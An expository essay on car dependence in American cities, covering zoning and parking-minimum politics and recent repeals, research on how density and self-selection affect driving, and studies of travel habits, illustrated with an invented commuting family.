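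### Why the rules last

Homeowners have a lot of influence in local politics. The economist William Fischel argued in *The Homevoter Hypothesis* (2001) that most owners' largest asset is their house, which they cannot insure against a decline in the neighborhood. They therefore vote in local elections and go to hearings to oppose anything that might lower its value. People who would move into a new apartment building often live in another town and may not yet know they would want to move. A housing shortage also raises the value of existing owners' homes.

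Opponents of a development can use parking rules to act on these worries. A builder in Boston can ask the zoning board for a waiver, but the process is slow and invites objections from neighbors. City Councilor Sharon Durkan told Mass Transit that people turn to parking when they cannot find another way to stop a development.

Mattioli and colleagues place these local interests in a larger system with five elements, each of which supports the others.

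The first is the car industry. A car plant must run at about 85 percent of capacity to break even, so manufacturers need high sales even when demand is weak. They advertise, lobby for roads and promote suburban development. The industry employs so many people in a few places that governments tend to rescue it in recessions, often while cutting transit.

Roads and parking make cars useful. They also open up land for low-density building, and they take street space and public money that buses and trams could have used.

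Low-density land use, in turn, keeps up the demand for cars and wider roads and makes a good transit network harder to run. It may also change how people vote, since suburban residents who drive everywhere have little to gain from spending on buses. Suburban voters differ from others partly because conservatives choose to live in suburbs, but one researcher cited in the review argues that suburban life also changes people's politics.

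Poor public transport leads more people to buy cars and gives developers less reason to build near stations. Mattioli and colleagues report that transit quality varies considerably among places with similar densities, and that coordinated timetables and shared fares can make transit workable even in fairly spread-out areas. Britain instead deregulated local buses outside London in the 1980s. Fares rose substantially, passenger numbers fell, and the companies that profited then fought attempts to regulate them again.

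The last element is car culture, in which people come to see driving as normal and buses as something for the poor or the young. Motorists become an important voting bloc, and politicians treat road building as a sign of competence.

The review relies mostly on historical studies, many of them about English-speaking countries, and does not estimate how strong any of the links are. It shows who benefited from a rule better than it shows that the rule survived because they benefited. For example, developers who build on farmland gain from wide roads and cheap lots at the edge of the city, but a developer who wants to put apartments on a small urban lot loses money to a parking minimum. In Omaha, a developer spoke in favor of lowering the minimum, while residents worried about where the cars would go. Resistance to repealing parking minimums and apartment bans seems to come more from homeowners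 than from businesses.

Mattioli also argues in *Understanding the political economy of car dependence* (2022) that a successful strategy must address all five elements at once. That may be true of car dependence as a whole, but cities have changed individual rules without waiting for the rest.

### Would people choose this anyway?

A simpler explanation for the rules is that residents want them. Euclid partly supports this view, because buyers had chosen restricted neighborhoods before the village required them. When Ambler sued, the land on both sides of its tract already held houses under private restrictions, and the company's own lawyers said that owners had always made such agreements when they wanted them. The complaints about parking are also real. One Kansas City resident told KCUR that she went home without seeing a soccer match because she was in a wheelchair and could not find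 a place to park.

But if nobody wanted to live in apartments, there would be no need to ban them. Sutherland worried that one apartment building would be followed by others, which could only happen if tenants kept coming. Zoning also binds every owner in a district, including those who would rather sell to a builder, while a private agreement binds only people who signed it or bought land subject to it. The vote reflects what current residents want but leaves out people who want to move in and cannot afford to.

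Houston has had many of the rules that require building for cars, although it has never zoned land by use and its voters rejected the idea most recently in 1993. It is one of the most spread-out large cities in the country and is often cited as evidence that zoning matters little. But for decades the city required parking at most new buildings outside downtown. Private deed restrictions limit many neighborhoods to single houses, and the city can sue to enforce them. Until 1998, a new detached house generally needed a lot of 5,000 square feet. That year Houston allowed lots as small as 1,400 square feet inside its inner ring highway, and builders replaced many older houses there with rows of townhouses, evidently meeting a demand that the old limit had blocked.

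Despite the townhouses, builders far from Houston's center kept putting up detached houses on cheap land near highways, as one would expect from the effect of fast roads on where people live. A city can therefore sprawl without conventional zoning. But strict rules stop a neighborhood from growing denser later, when land has become expensive and more people would accept a smaller home to live there.

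### Repeal and what builders did next

Cities have been dropping parking minimums at a growing rate. In April 2026, Kansas City voted 11 to 2 to repeal a requirement from 1951. An Illinois law that took effect on June 1, 2026, bars municipalities from requiring parking within half a mile of a train station or transit hub, or within an eighth of a mile of most fixed transit routes. Montero (2026), in *Illinois already killed parking mandates. Chicago should finish the job*, calculates that the law covers 96 percent of Chicago's population. He chairs an advocacy group that wants the city to delete its remaining requirements, which would apply mainly to places such as airport land and cemeteries.

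On November 18, 2026, Boston's city council voted 9 to 4 to end parking minimums for new housing, with a delay until early 2029 in three neighborhoods (WHDH, *Boston City Council approves proposal to remove parking requirements*, 2026). The city's Zoning Commission still has to approve the change before it becomes law. Councilor Julia Mejia, who voted no, argued that many working-class families need a car. That is true in much of the city, but developers could still build parking under the proposal.

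Early results show that many builders provide less parking when cities relax their minimums. C. J. Gabbe, Gregory Pierce and Gordon Clowers studied 868 residential developments in Seattle after the city reduced or removed minimums in central areas and near frequent transit. They reported in 2020 that builders had provided 40 percent less parking than the old rules would have required. Buffalo abolished its minimums in 2017. Daniel Hess and Jeffrey Rehler examined 36 major projects from the next two years and found that 47 percent had fewer spaces than the old code required. Most of the reduction came from buildings that combined homes with shops or offices. Single-use projects together provided more parking than the old minimum.

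So the rules constrained only some builders. Neither study can show how many homes were built only because the rules changed, since both looked at projects builders had already decided to build. Researchers have used San Francisco's housing lotteries to test whether residents with fewer parking spaces also drive less.

California has gone furthest in overriding local zoning near transit. Senate Bill 79, signed in October 2025, took effect on July 1, 2026. According to the California Department of Housing and Community Development, it allows qualifying housing near certain transit stops on land zoned for homes, businesses or both. Manatt's *SB 79*, a law firm's summary, says cities must allow buildings up to 95 feet tall and up to 160 homes per acre, with the limits depending on the stop and the distance from it. That maximum density is about three times that of the one-space building in the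 parking example. The law already applies in seven counties, including Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, says in Davis Vanguard's *SB 79 Takes Effect, Opening New Era for Transit-Oriented Housing* (2026) that it will allow about 1.5 million more homes. His estimate covers what the law makes possible, and owners will not redevelop every site. Kushner (2026) reports in *More diverse housing types could result from new laws in California* that the governor signed another package of housing bills at the end of September 2026.

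Cities still have ways to limit SB 79. They can permanently exclude certain industrial areas and land without a walking route to the station, and they can delay the law elsewhere, according to Holland & Knight's *Tracking SB 79 Implementation Before the Train Leaves the Station*. Some delays can last until about 2031. Housing groups have sued several cities, accusing them of applying these exceptions too broadly. They allege that San Diego excluded sites within blocks of trolley stations because of small gaps in the sidewalk, according to the California Association of Realtors' *C.A.R.-backed group sues three California cities* (2026). The association sponsors one of the plaintiffs, so this is one side's account. If it is accurate, the city's failure to make streets walkable has become a legal reason to keep apartments away from transit.

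Another dispute is about how to count trains. State guidance calls for rezoning within a quarter mile of a station where 48 to 71 commuter trains stop each day. Mass Transit's *SANDAG wanted less housing by some North County train stations* reports that 56 stop at Solana Beach on a weekday, but San Diego's regional planning agency counted each rail line separately and left the station off its map. Housing groups sued the agency in September 2026. The lawsuits over San Diego, San Francisco, Montebello and the regional map concern how local officials apply SB 79, and no plaintiff is asking a court to strike it down. Starting in January 2027, a city that rejects a qualifying project in a well-off area with good schools and jobs, which the state calls "high resource", will be presumed to have broken state housing law.

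It is too early to measure how many homes SB 79 has added, since apartment buildings take years to plan and build. An earlier reform in Chicago gives some reason for caution. In 2013 and 2015, the city allowed larger buildings with less parking near train stations. Yonah Freemark, then a researcher at MIT, found that property prices rose on the affected land, but builders did not get permits for more homes there over the next five years.

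## Do suburbs make people drive, or do drivers choose suburbs?

California's new apartments near train stations will reduce driving only if the people who move in drive less than they would have elsewhere. If the apartments attract mostly people who never drove much, driving will fall little. The same doubt applies to the idea that suburbs lock people into driving. That idea holds only if urban form changes how much people drive, the change is large enough to matter for fuel and emissions, and people in spread-out places had no easy way to choose otherwise.

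One can accept some of these claims and reject others. A critic might agree that the subdivision makes the invented family's parents drive more, but argue that because the parents knew about the commutes when they bought the house, they are not locked in.

### Residential self-selection

Suburban households in the United States drive more than city households, partly because different people live in the two places. People tend to choose neighborhoods that suit the way they already prefer to travel, which is called residential self-selection. Those who dislike driving look for apartments near stations, for example, while those with several cars look for homes with driveways. Researchers can use survey data to adjust for differences in income or number of children, but travel preferences are harder to measure.

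Suppose the family's 216 miles a week is typical of its subdivision, and households in an older neighborhood near downtown drive 100 miles. The family then moves to the older neighborhood. Its trips get shorter, but the parents enjoy driving more than their new neighbors do, so the family still drives 140 miles. The move reduces its driving by 76 miles, but the difference in typical driving between the two neighborhoods is 116 miles. Comparing the two neighborhoods would therefore overstate the effect of the neighborhood by about half.

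Sorting can also hide an effect. Ewing and Cervero (2017) give the example of Mexico City, where many low-income workers live in cheap housing on the outskirts and commute by public transport, while wealthier people live near the center and drive more. Simply comparing the two groups would suggest that living far out makes people drive less.

New housing can reduce driving even when people sort themselves into neighborhoods that suit how they prefer to travel. A woman who dislikes driving might live in a subdivision because she cannot afford one of the few apartments near the station. If builders add more apartments there and rents fall, she can move and sell her car. She would choose the apartment because she dislikes driving, but without it she would still be driving. Jonathan Levine, a planning researcher, has long argued that this kind of sorting is one of the ways development changes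 travel.

### What doubling the density does

For decades, researchers have compared how much people drive in dense and spread-out neighborhoods. Ewing and Cervero (2010), in *Travel and the Built Environment*, averaged the results available at the end of 2009. The average elasticity of driving with respect to population density was −0.04, meaning that a one percent increase in density goes with a 0.04 percent decrease in driving.

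With an elasticity of −0.04, doubling density reduces driving by about 3 percent. Doubling is much larger than a one percent change, so the calculation uses the elasticity as an exponent, which puts driving at 2^(−0.04), or 0.973, of its earlier level.

In 2017, planning researcher Mark Stevens published an analysis of 37 studies that estimated the elasticity of driving with respect to density at −0.22, which means that doubling density cuts driving by about 14 percent. Stevens nonetheless concluded that compact development features "do not appear to have much influence on driving". Ewing and Cervero, whose own estimate for density was much smaller, replied that he had understated his results. They pointed out that −0.22 is about as large as common estimates of how driving responds to fuel prices, and that density is only one of several features a city can change. Stevens was considering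 how hard it is to make an existing neighborhood denser, which is a fair concern where residents oppose it.

They also disagreed about method. Ewing and Cervero had taken weighted averages, while Stevens used meta-regression, which adjusts the combined estimate for patterns across studies. For example, if studies that control for self-selection report smaller effects, the method can shift the estimate toward those smaller effects. But only ten of his 37 studies controlled for self-selection, and some estimates for individual features came from as few as 18 studies. Some of the results were also odd. After the adjustments, mixing homes with shops and offices appeared to increase driving.

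Stevens also corrected for selective reporting, since researchers may be more likely to publish large effects. Ewing and Cervero doubted that this was possible with a sample of only published studies, though they admitted their argument might be weak. Their objection isn't decisive, because the correction depends on whether less precise studies report larger effects, which can be checked without unpublished studies. The small sample is a better reason to doubt the 14 percent figure.

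*Urban form and driving* (2017), the working version of a 2018 article by Duranton and Turner, matches a national travel survey of about 100,000 metropolitan households to maps of where Americans live and work, instead of pooling small studies. It measures density as the number of residents and jobs within 10 kilometers (about 6 miles) of each home. Most of its estimates of the elasticity of driving with respect to density are between −0.07 and −0.10.

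| Estimate | Elasticity | Change in driving if density doubles | The family's 216 miles become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ewing and Cervero, 2010 | −0.04 | −3% | 210 |
| Duranton and Turner | −0.07 to −0.10 | −5% to −7% | 206 to 202 |
| Stevens, 2017 | −0.22 | −14% | 185 |

Duranton and Turner checked for sorting in several ways. When they accounted for each household's income, age, education and size, their estimate of density's effect on driving hardly changed, which makes it less likely that unobserved differences explain the pattern. They also used underground geology much as Baum-Snow used the 1947 highway plan. Aquifers and the risk of earthquakes and landslides affect how densely builders can build, but give residents no obvious reason to drive more or less. They found that sorting and density both had small effects on driving.

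They use an extreme case to show how weakly density affects driving. The tenth of Americans who live at the lowest densities occupy about 83 percent of the land in the continental United States. If the government moved them all onto an area the size of the one that the most densely housed tenth now occupies, their surroundings would become 867 times as dense, and total driving would fall by only about 5 percent. At an elasticity of −0.08, the people who moved would drive about 40 percent less, but they are only a tenth of the population.

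Ordinary planning would reduce driving less. A new apartment building draws many of its tenants from elsewhere in the region, and the places they leave become slightly less dense. According to Duranton and Turner, the people who stay then drive a little more, which offsets part of the reduction.

### Nearness to destinations

If a builder put a second house on every lot in the family's subdivision, density would double, but the jobs at the hospital and the warehouse would still be 12 and 9 miles away. A corner grocer would save the family 6 of its 216 miles, while halving the distance to both jobs would save 105.

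Planners distinguish density from destination accessibility, which is how many jobs, shops and services people can easily reach from home. Ewing and Cervero treat density mainly as a stand-in for other features. They describe the suburbs of Portland, Oregon, as fairly dense but still car-dependent away from the light rail lines.

In Ewing and Cervero's 2010 averages, driving responded about five times as strongly to distance from downtown (an elasticity of 0.22) as to population density. The number of jobs within reach by car had about as large an effect as distance. Stevens's elasticity for distance was larger, at 0.63. Ewing and Cervero say these figures mean driving falls by 22 or 63 percent when the distance halves, but the same arithmetic as before gives about 14 and 35 percent.

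Duranton and Turner found that distance from downtown had almost no effect once they accounted for local density, with an elasticity of only 0.015. The results are less contradictory than they look, because their measure of density includes jobs and covers an area 12 miles across, so it captures much of what a household can reach. Distance from downtown is also a poor measure of access to jobs when most of a region's jobs are elsewhere, as the family's are.

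The studies still disagree widely about the effect of changing several features together. Doubling density and halving the distance to downtown would cut driving by about 16 percent according to Ewing and Cervero's 2010 figures, 45 percent according to Stevens's and 6 percent according to Duranton and Turner's. The 45 percent figure is the least reliable, because multiplying two uncertain estimates compounds their errors.

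Duranton and Turner's survey data also show that people in denser places make slightly more trips than people elsewhere, but their trips are shorter. In the formula for the family's fuel, density therefore lowers the total by reducing miles per trip. Commutes account for only 27 percent of the distance households drive but for about half of the effect of density.

Adding homes can still bring shops and transit closer eventually, but the extra homes reduce driving much less if zoning keeps the shops out.

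### A housing lottery in San Francisco

The cleanest way to remove self-selection would be to assign people to homes at random. San Francisco comes close to doing this. The city requires most new buildings with ten or more homes to set some aside at below-market prices, and it allocates those homes by lottery. Entry is free, and across 59 lotteries held between 2015 and 2018, the average application had a 1.5 percent chance of success. People therefore tend to enter whatever lotteries they can and live where they happen to win.

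Millard-Ball, West and colleagues (2022), in *What do residential lotteries show us about transportation choices?*, used records of 107,310 applications to check whether car owners were skipping buildings without parking. If they were, households would have been less likely to enter lotteries for buildings that differed in parking from the first one they had tried. The researchers found almost no such pattern for parking or for access to transit. They then sent a survey to 2,654 households in the lottery buildings, and 779 replied.

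About 38 percent of households in buildings without parking owned a car, compared with more than 81 percent in buildings with at least one space per home. Households in buildings with more parking also drove more often and took transit less.

Parking may not account for the whole gap of 43 percentage points, because buildings with less parking tend to be nearer to good transit. After adjusting for transit, walking and cycling access, Millard-Ball and colleagues estimated that an extra 0.43 spaces per home made a household about 12 percentage points more likely to own a car. At that rate, going from no spaces to one per home would add about 28 points, or roughly two-thirds of the gap.

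Transit access had a smaller effect. Improving it from the level of an outer neighborhood to the city's median would raise the share of commuters using transit rather than a car by 6.5 percentage points.

The survey recorded how often people drove, but not how far, so it doesn't give an elasticity to compare with the others. It also reached only people who still lived in the buildings in 2019, so it missed anyone who had left because of the parking. The respondents had qualified for affordable housing, though a two-person household earning up to $118,200 could qualify for many of the homes.

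The most important limit on this finding is that San Francisco has good transit. A household there can give up its car and still get to work, and people in buildings with less parking were no less likely to have a job. If the invented family lost its driveway, the parents would still need to get to the hospital and the warehouse, and would probably park on the street.

### People who move

Another way to tell whether neighborhoods or their residents explain differences in driving is to follow households when they move. If a household's driving changes to match its new neighbors', the neighborhoods explain the difference, and if its driving stays the same, the residents do.

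The economist Eva Lyubich's 2023 working paper, *The Role of People vs. Places in Individual Carbon Emissions*, uses two decades of American census records to track how households' carbon emissions from home energy and commuting changed when they moved. After a move, emissions changed by about 60 percent of the average difference between the old and new neighborhoods. If households in one neighborhood emitted 10 tons a year and those in another emitted 6, a household moving from the first to the second would cut its emissions by about 2.4 tons. The figure was 90 percent for moves between cities. Emissions rose after moves to high-emission places about as much as they fell after moves in the other direction.

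In *The Role of People versus Places in Individual Carbon Emissions*, Lyubich (2025) estimates that changing a neighborhood from one standard deviation above the mean to one below, a very large change, would lower its residents' emissions by about 40 percent. That total includes heating and electricity and leaves out trips to shops and swimming practice, so the estimate does not mean a 40 percent reduction in driving. Differences between places also include climate and how power companies generate electricity, which are unrelated to street layout. Most people appear in the records only twice, so Lyubich could not rule out that some moved because they had already decided to change how they traveled.

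Results from Helsinki give much less support to the idea that neighborhoods affect how much people drive. Finland requires regular car inspections that record the odometer, which makes driving unusually easy to measure. In *Do I drive further or move closer?*, Ahonen, Akbar and Warnes (2024) found that lasting differences between drivers accounted for more than half of the variation in the distance they drove, while neighborhoods accounted for 0.5 percent. Transit became faster relative to driving between 2015 and 2018, but average driving in the region hardly changed.

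Neighborhoods can explain a small share of the variation in driving and still have a sizable effect on it. For example, residents of two equally large neighborhoods might drive an average of 180 and 220 miles a week, with a standard deviation of 100 miles within each. The neighborhood would explain only about 4 percent of the variation among individuals, but people who moved from the second to the first and matched its average would drive 18 percent less. With the same spread among individuals, Helsinki's 0.5 percent would correspond to a small difference between the averages, about 7 percent.

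Helsinki is also a single region with good transit even in many of its outer areas, so its neighborhoods may differ less than a subdivision and a downtown in the United States. Within the region, Ahonen and colleagues found that people with faster transit nearby drove less and were less likely to own a car. Newcomers from places with more driving tended to keep driving more than established residents, while people who moved out to such places increased their driving. Lyubich found no such difference between the two directions of moving, though her data do not cover all driving.

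*Exploring the causal effects of the built environment on travel behavior* studies households in Shanghai that were given replacement homes after demolition, and so had less freedom to choose a neighborhood that suited how they travel. The study found that higher density and a mix of land uses reduced driving by making car ownership less likely, and that better transit service had a stronger effect.

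Studies that control for attitudes toward travel can also underestimate how much neighborhoods affect driving. Tao (2024) argues in *Linking residential mobility with daily mobility*, an analysis of Dutch movers, that neighborhoods change those attitudes over time. If ten years in a subdivision have made a family fonder of driving, comparing it only with city families who are equally fond of driving leaves out part of the subdivision's effect.

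### What suburban households get in return

Wanting to drive and wanting a large house are different preferences. Parents in a subdivision may dislike their commutes and still think a yard and a quiet street are worth it. The best-known defenses of sprawl concern the preference for a large house, and they would hold even if the layout of suburbs caused all the extra driving.

Peter Gordon and Harry Richardson argued in a 1997 article on compact cities that most Americans prefer low-density suburbs, and that commutes remain tolerable because employers move there too. In *Sprawl: A Compact History* (2005), Robert Bruegmann pointed out that people who could afford to were leaving crowded city centers long before the car. He argued that mass suburbs gave ordinary families the privacy, space and mobility that only the rich once had. Edward Glaeser and Matthew Kahn concluded in *Sprawl and Urban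 Growth* (2004) that sprawl resulted mainly from the car rather than from bad policy. They thought its most serious social harm fell on people too poor to own a car.

Duranton and Turner's data support part of this case. In a single day's travel, doubling density was associated with about 9 percent less driving but only 2 percent less travel time, because traffic is slower in dense places. Suburban residents therefore drive farther without spending much more time traveling. They can also reach far more jobs by car than by bus.

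But people can choose only among homes that exist, at the prices they face. Where zoning bans apartments and parking rules raise the cost of building them, the sale of a detached house doesn't show whether the family preferred it or found nothing else it could afford near a good school.

Levine and two colleagues tried to tell these cases apart by comparing Boston, which has many older walkable neighborhoods, with Atlanta, which has few. They reported in 2005 that people who wanted to live in a walkable neighborhood were considerably more likely to live in one in Boston than in Atlanta. A shortage of such neighborhoods in Atlanta would produce this difference. The townhouses that followed Houston's change in lot sizes are similar evidence.

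Surveys suggest that many people want some parts of a compact neighborhood but not others. Ewing and Cervero cite a study of the Salt Lake City region in which residents wanted shops, transit and jobs within a reasonable distance, but not dense housing nearby. These wishes partly conflict, because shops and buses need customers nearby. A row of townhouses or a few apartment buildings near a main street might satisfy many of these residents, but not someone who wants both a large lot and a supermarket within walking distance.

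Interest in living without a car is also broad in the United States, across incomes, ages, races and types of neighborhood, according to ASU News' *ASU study finds Americans' attitudes toward car-free living are changing* (2026). People who had lived without a car were more likely to be interested in doing so again. The researchers suggest that the experience may encourage car-free living, but self-selection could also explain this, since people who like the idea are more likely to have tried it. Stating an interest in a survey is also weaker evidence of demand than paying more for a smaller home.

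### The weakest premise

There is good evidence that urban form changes how much people drive. The San Francisco lottery results are hard to explain by sorting, in which people choose neighborhoods that suit how they already prefer to travel. Most of the other studies find an effect in the same direction after accounting for sorting. The Helsinki findings suggest that the effect may be small in some places and that people may respond slowly.

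Doubling density alone probably reduces driving by 5 to 7 percent. That range comes from the largest sample and lies between the two pooled estimates. For the invented family, it would save about half a gallon of fuel a week, while doubling their cars' fuel economy would save 4 gallons. Bringing jobs and shops closer as well should save more, but the estimates vary too much to support a single figure. Most neighborhoods also take decades to double in density, if they ever do.

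The weakest premise is that people could not easily have chosen otherwise. It holds for someone who wants an apartment near work in a town that bans apartments, but not for someone who could afford an apartment near work and prefers the subdivision. These studies show that both kinds of people exist, but not how many there are of each. The family may well have chosen its house freely, but the parents can't get to their jobs without their cars unless they find new jobs or sell the house.

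## How driving becomes habit, household commitment and social expectation

Suppose a fast, frequent bus starts running from the invented family's corner to the warehouse. The parent who works there might keep driving out of habit, without ever looking at the timetable. The family might already be paying for the car whether or not she uses it. Or her manager might schedule shifts that end after the last bus, because everyone else at the warehouse drives. A traffic count would be the same in each case, but different events would get her to stop driving. A month of roadworks might break the habit, and the car loan will eventually end, but the shifts will probably change only if enough of her coworkers also want to take the bus.

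### How a commute becomes automatic

A commuting habit starts with a decision. Someone who takes a new job compares the drive with the bus, perhaps after trying both, and chooses one. If the drive goes well, she repeats it from the same driveway at the same time of day, and eventually those surroundings prompt her to drive before she considers another option. Psychologists call such surroundings cues, and they define a habit by the automatic response to cues, not just by how often a person does something. In a study published in 2010, Phillippa Lally and colleagues asked volunteers to repeat a simple daily action, such as drinking a glass of water with lunch. The action typically took 66 days to become about as automatic as it would get, but the time ranged from 18 days to an estimated 254.

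A habit saves effort, but it also makes people less likely to look for alternatives. Bas Verplanken, Henk Aarts and Ad van Knippenberg reported in 1997 that people with strong travel habits looked at less information before choosing how to make a trip. If the bus service improves, a habitual driver may be one of the last to hear about it, and she can stay locked in to driving just because reconsidering takes attention.

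Researchers struggle to tell satisfied drivers from habitual ones, because both drive every day and would say that driving suits them. Better evidence comes from times when something interrupted people's travel or someone tried to change it.

### The London Underground strike

London Underground staff began a 48-hour strike on the evening of February 4, 2014, closing 171 of the network's 270 stations for at least part of that time. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) used fare card records to follow 18,113 people who took the Underground every working morning in the weeks around the strike. They compared commuters whose journeys changed during the strike with those whose journeys did not, and looked at who returned to their old route afterward.

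Larcom and colleagues paid special attention to people who had made exactly the same trip every working day before the strike. A week after the strike ended, the share using different stations was about 5 percentage points higher among those who had changed their journey during it than among those who had not. The difference is only 2.6 points when people whose usual station closed are compared with the rest. The researchers prefer the larger figure because, in the smaller one, people who lost only a connecting station count as unaffected. But people who changed their journey during the strike may have been more willing to experiment in general, so the larger figure could be too high.

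Commuters who kept to a new route after their old one reopened presumably preferred it, and they could have found it earlier. Average travel time fell by about 20 seconds on a 32-minute trip, counting the large majority who went back to their old route. Larcom and colleagues calculated that this saving, repeated every working day for four years, was worth about £380. Not trying another route would have made sense only for commuters who would have paid more than that to avoid a one-day trial.

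They attribute the missed opportunities to poor information. The Underground map distorts distances, and commuters in the areas where it distorts them most were generally more likely to switch routes. They also argue that two days is too short to form a new habit. That seems right about the new routes, but the old routes could still have been habits, which would explain why people who made the same trip every day had not looked for a better one.

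The records end on February 15, so the study shows only that people kept their new routes for about a week. Everyone in it already used public transport, and changing train routes is much easier than giving up a car.

### Letters and free bus rides at an airport

In *What we can learn from five naturalistic field experiments*, Kristal and Whillans (2019) tried to change how airport employees commuted without disrupting anything. They used "nudges", which encourage a choice without removing any options or making them much more expensive. The experiments are evidently the ones in the Behavioural Insights Team's *An Evaluation of Low Cost Workplace-Based Interventions* (2017), which identifies the airport as Heathrow. About half of Heathrow's 76,000 staff drove to work alone, and 61 percent of the drivers had said in a survey that they were interested in sharing a car.

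The researchers first sent 15,000 employees a letter about the airport's car-sharing scheme. Of these, 33 registered, or about 0.2 percent, compared with 0.05 percent of the nearly 40,000 staff who got no letter. Only three people who got the letter went on to share a car, compared with four who didn't get it. A second experiment emailed people who had registered but never shared a car, giving some of them the names of possible partners, and one person started sharing.

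The next offer was a free week on the bus, partly to get people past their first ride. Of the 7,560 employees offered it, 103 took the free week, and eight of those later bought a discounted travelcard. Employees who got only a letter with bus information bought travelcards at about the same rate. Reminding people that they had not used their free week also made no difference.

In the last experiment, 790 employees received a personal travel plan with bus times, car-sharing options and discounts. They cut their solo driving by an average of 0.61 days, and a comparison group without plans cut theirs by 0.62. Only 21 people signed up for the one-to-one advice session offered with the plan. Eleven were given a session, and four of them attended.

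Kristal and Whillans also tested whether they could rule out effects large enough for their samples to detect. They could in four of the five experiments, but not in the first, because the letters led a few more people to register.

Habit could explain these failures, but so could the practical advantages of driving. Employers at Heathrow paid for parking passes worth between £600 and £3,500 a year. Drivers described their commutes as quick and easy, and many worked shifts that were hard to match with anyone else's. Someone who parks for free and would take much longer by bus has reason to ignore a letter even without a habit of driving. The 61 percent who were interested in car sharing may also have said so out of politeness, or may have liked the idea in general but not sharing an early commute with a particular colleague.

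### Reaching people when the cues change

Verplanken and his colleagues would say the letters arrived at the wrong time. According to their habit discontinuity hypothesis, a habit weakens when its cues disappear, for example when someone moves house or starts a new job. For a while, that person has to think about how to travel, and can be influenced by information they would have ignored a month earlier. The hypothesis doesn't predict that moving alone reduces driving, because someone who reconsiders may well decide to drive.

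In 2016, Verplanken and Deborah Roy published a direct test with 800 people, matching those who had recently moved with an equal number of similar people who had not. Some in each group received encouragement and information about living more sustainably. Eight weeks later, the intervention had changed behavior more among the movers, and the advantage seemed to last for about three months after a move. However, the study relied on what people said they did, and only some of the 25 behaviors it covered were related to travel.

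The strike and the airport experiments fit the hypothesis, since commuters changed when something interrupted them and hardly at all when nothing did. But the strike closed stations, while the airport letters didn't take away anyone's car or free parking. Taking a different train is also too different from giving up a car for the comparison to be conclusive. The Behavioural Insights Team recommended approaching people when they move or change jobs. Sending the same travel plans to new and long-serving staff at Heathrow could have tested that advice.

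Even if the hypothesis is right, a disruption alone may not achieve much. The strike led only about 1 in 20 affected commuters to make a lasting change. If it broke commuters' habits, most of them quickly formed the same ones again.

### Teenagers during the oil crises

The first experience of driving may matter for much longer than a disruption does. Severen and van Benthem (2019), in *Formative Experiences and the Price of Gasoline*, found that Americans who reached driving age during the oil crises of the 1970s drove slightly less decades later. In the 2000 census, people who had turned 15 just after gasoline prices started to soar in 1979 were 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points less likely to drive to work than the trend among slightly older and younger people would predict. Greater use of transit accounted for at least half of the difference.

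A single price shock could coincide with something else that affected the same teenagers, so the main analysis uses changes in gasoline prices in different states over nearly four decades. It compares, for example, 36-year-olds in one state with people who were 36 there in other years and had seen different prices as teenagers. People who saw the price double between ages 15 and 17 were about 0.4 percentage points less likely to drive to work as adults, from an average of 88 percent. The effect on distance was larger. Those with a car drove 3.4 to 8.2 percent fewer miles a year. For the invented family's 216 miles a week, that would be 7 to 18 fewer miles, similar to the estimated effect of doubling density.

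Price changes before age 15 or after 18 had no such lasting effect. The price level also mattered much less than the change in price, so people who grew up with steadily expensive gasoline did not drive noticeably less than those who grew up with steadily cheap gasoline.

Severen and van Benthem tested two other explanations. The first is that oil crises often come with recessions, and people who start work in a recession may earn less for years and drive less as a result. They estimate that this accounts for at most 24 percent of the effect. The second is that teenagers put off learning to drive and never caught up. But when states raised the minimum driving age, which also delays learning, people did not drive less later in life.

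Severen and van Benthem think the remaining effect arose because the price shock changed either how much people liked driving or how expensive they believed it to be. The effect doesn't look much like a habit, because most of these people must have moved house or changed jobs at least once before researchers observed them, and the cues they learned to drive with would have been gone. It also doesn't fit the standard economic models of habit, in which behavior depends on all of a person's past consumption and the most recent years count most.

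Where people live still limits how far they can act on such a preference. In the comparison based on the 1979 crisis, the effect was larger in urban areas, where people had other ways to get to work. Someone who learned at 16 to be wary of gasoline prices and then bought a house in the family's subdivision would have had few ways to act on that wariness apart from buying a smaller car.

### A house, two jobs and a car loan

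The parents may find their habits the easiest thing to change. They chose a house between their two jobs and near a school, at a price that left enough for a car loan. Each choice depended on the others, so changing one now means changing several.

Owning a car also makes each extra trip cheap. Suppose the family's two cars cost $950 a month: $450 for the loan on the newer car, $260 for insurance, $120 for repairs and registration, and $120 for gasoline at $3.50 a gallon. Only the gasoline and some of the repairs depend on how far the family drives. The 6-mile round trip to the supermarket costs about 80 cents in fuel. A bus at $2 each way would cost one person five times as much.

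The family can't save money by selling only one car, either. The older one, which the parent who works at the warehouse drives, costs about $240 a month including gasoline. Without it, she would need 43 one-way taxi trips a month. At $22 each, they would cost about $950, as much as both cars together.

To live without any car, the family would have to move, ideally near the hospital, where one parent could walk to work and more buses run. The other parent would need a new job on a bus route and would earn $300 a month less. The family would also have one-time costs of $24,000: $19,000 to sell the house, $2,000 to move, and $3,000 to cover what they would still owe on the newer car after selling it.

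| Monthly cost | Stay, with two cars | Move, with no car |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | $1,900 | $2,400 |
| Cars | $950 | $0 |
| Buses, taxis and rental cars | $0 | $250 |
| Lower pay in the new job | $0 | $300 |
| One-time costs, spread over five years | $0 | $400 |
| Total | $2,850 | $3,350 |

Giving up the cars would cost the family $500 a month, even though the cars are expensive. That figure depends heavily on the family's commitments. If the second parent found equally well-paid work on a bus route, the cost would fall to $200. If the family also rented and had no house to sell, it would save about $120 a month by moving. The table leaves out the yard, the equity in the house and the daughter's change of school, all of which would make many families less willing to move.

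Household commitments also end at different times. The school year ends in June, while the car loan might end in three years and the mortgage in 25. So a good time to change jobs is often a bad time to sell the car. Moving house is one of the few times a family can reconsider all these commitments at once, which may be another reason people change how they travel when they move. If a study only compares movers with other people, it's hard to tell whether the movers changed for this reason or because moving broke their habits.

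### Cars that people can hardly afford

Poorer households have the same fixed costs and much less money to meet them. Transport researchers use the term "forced car ownership" for households that can barely afford a car but own one because they could not get to work or the shops without it. A single mother who takes home $2,200 a month might spend $250 on her car loan, $150 on insurance, and $100 each on gasoline and repairs, for a total of $600, or 27 percent of her income. If the transmission fails and the repair costs $1,500, she may have to choose between paying the rent and fixing the car she needs to keep her job.

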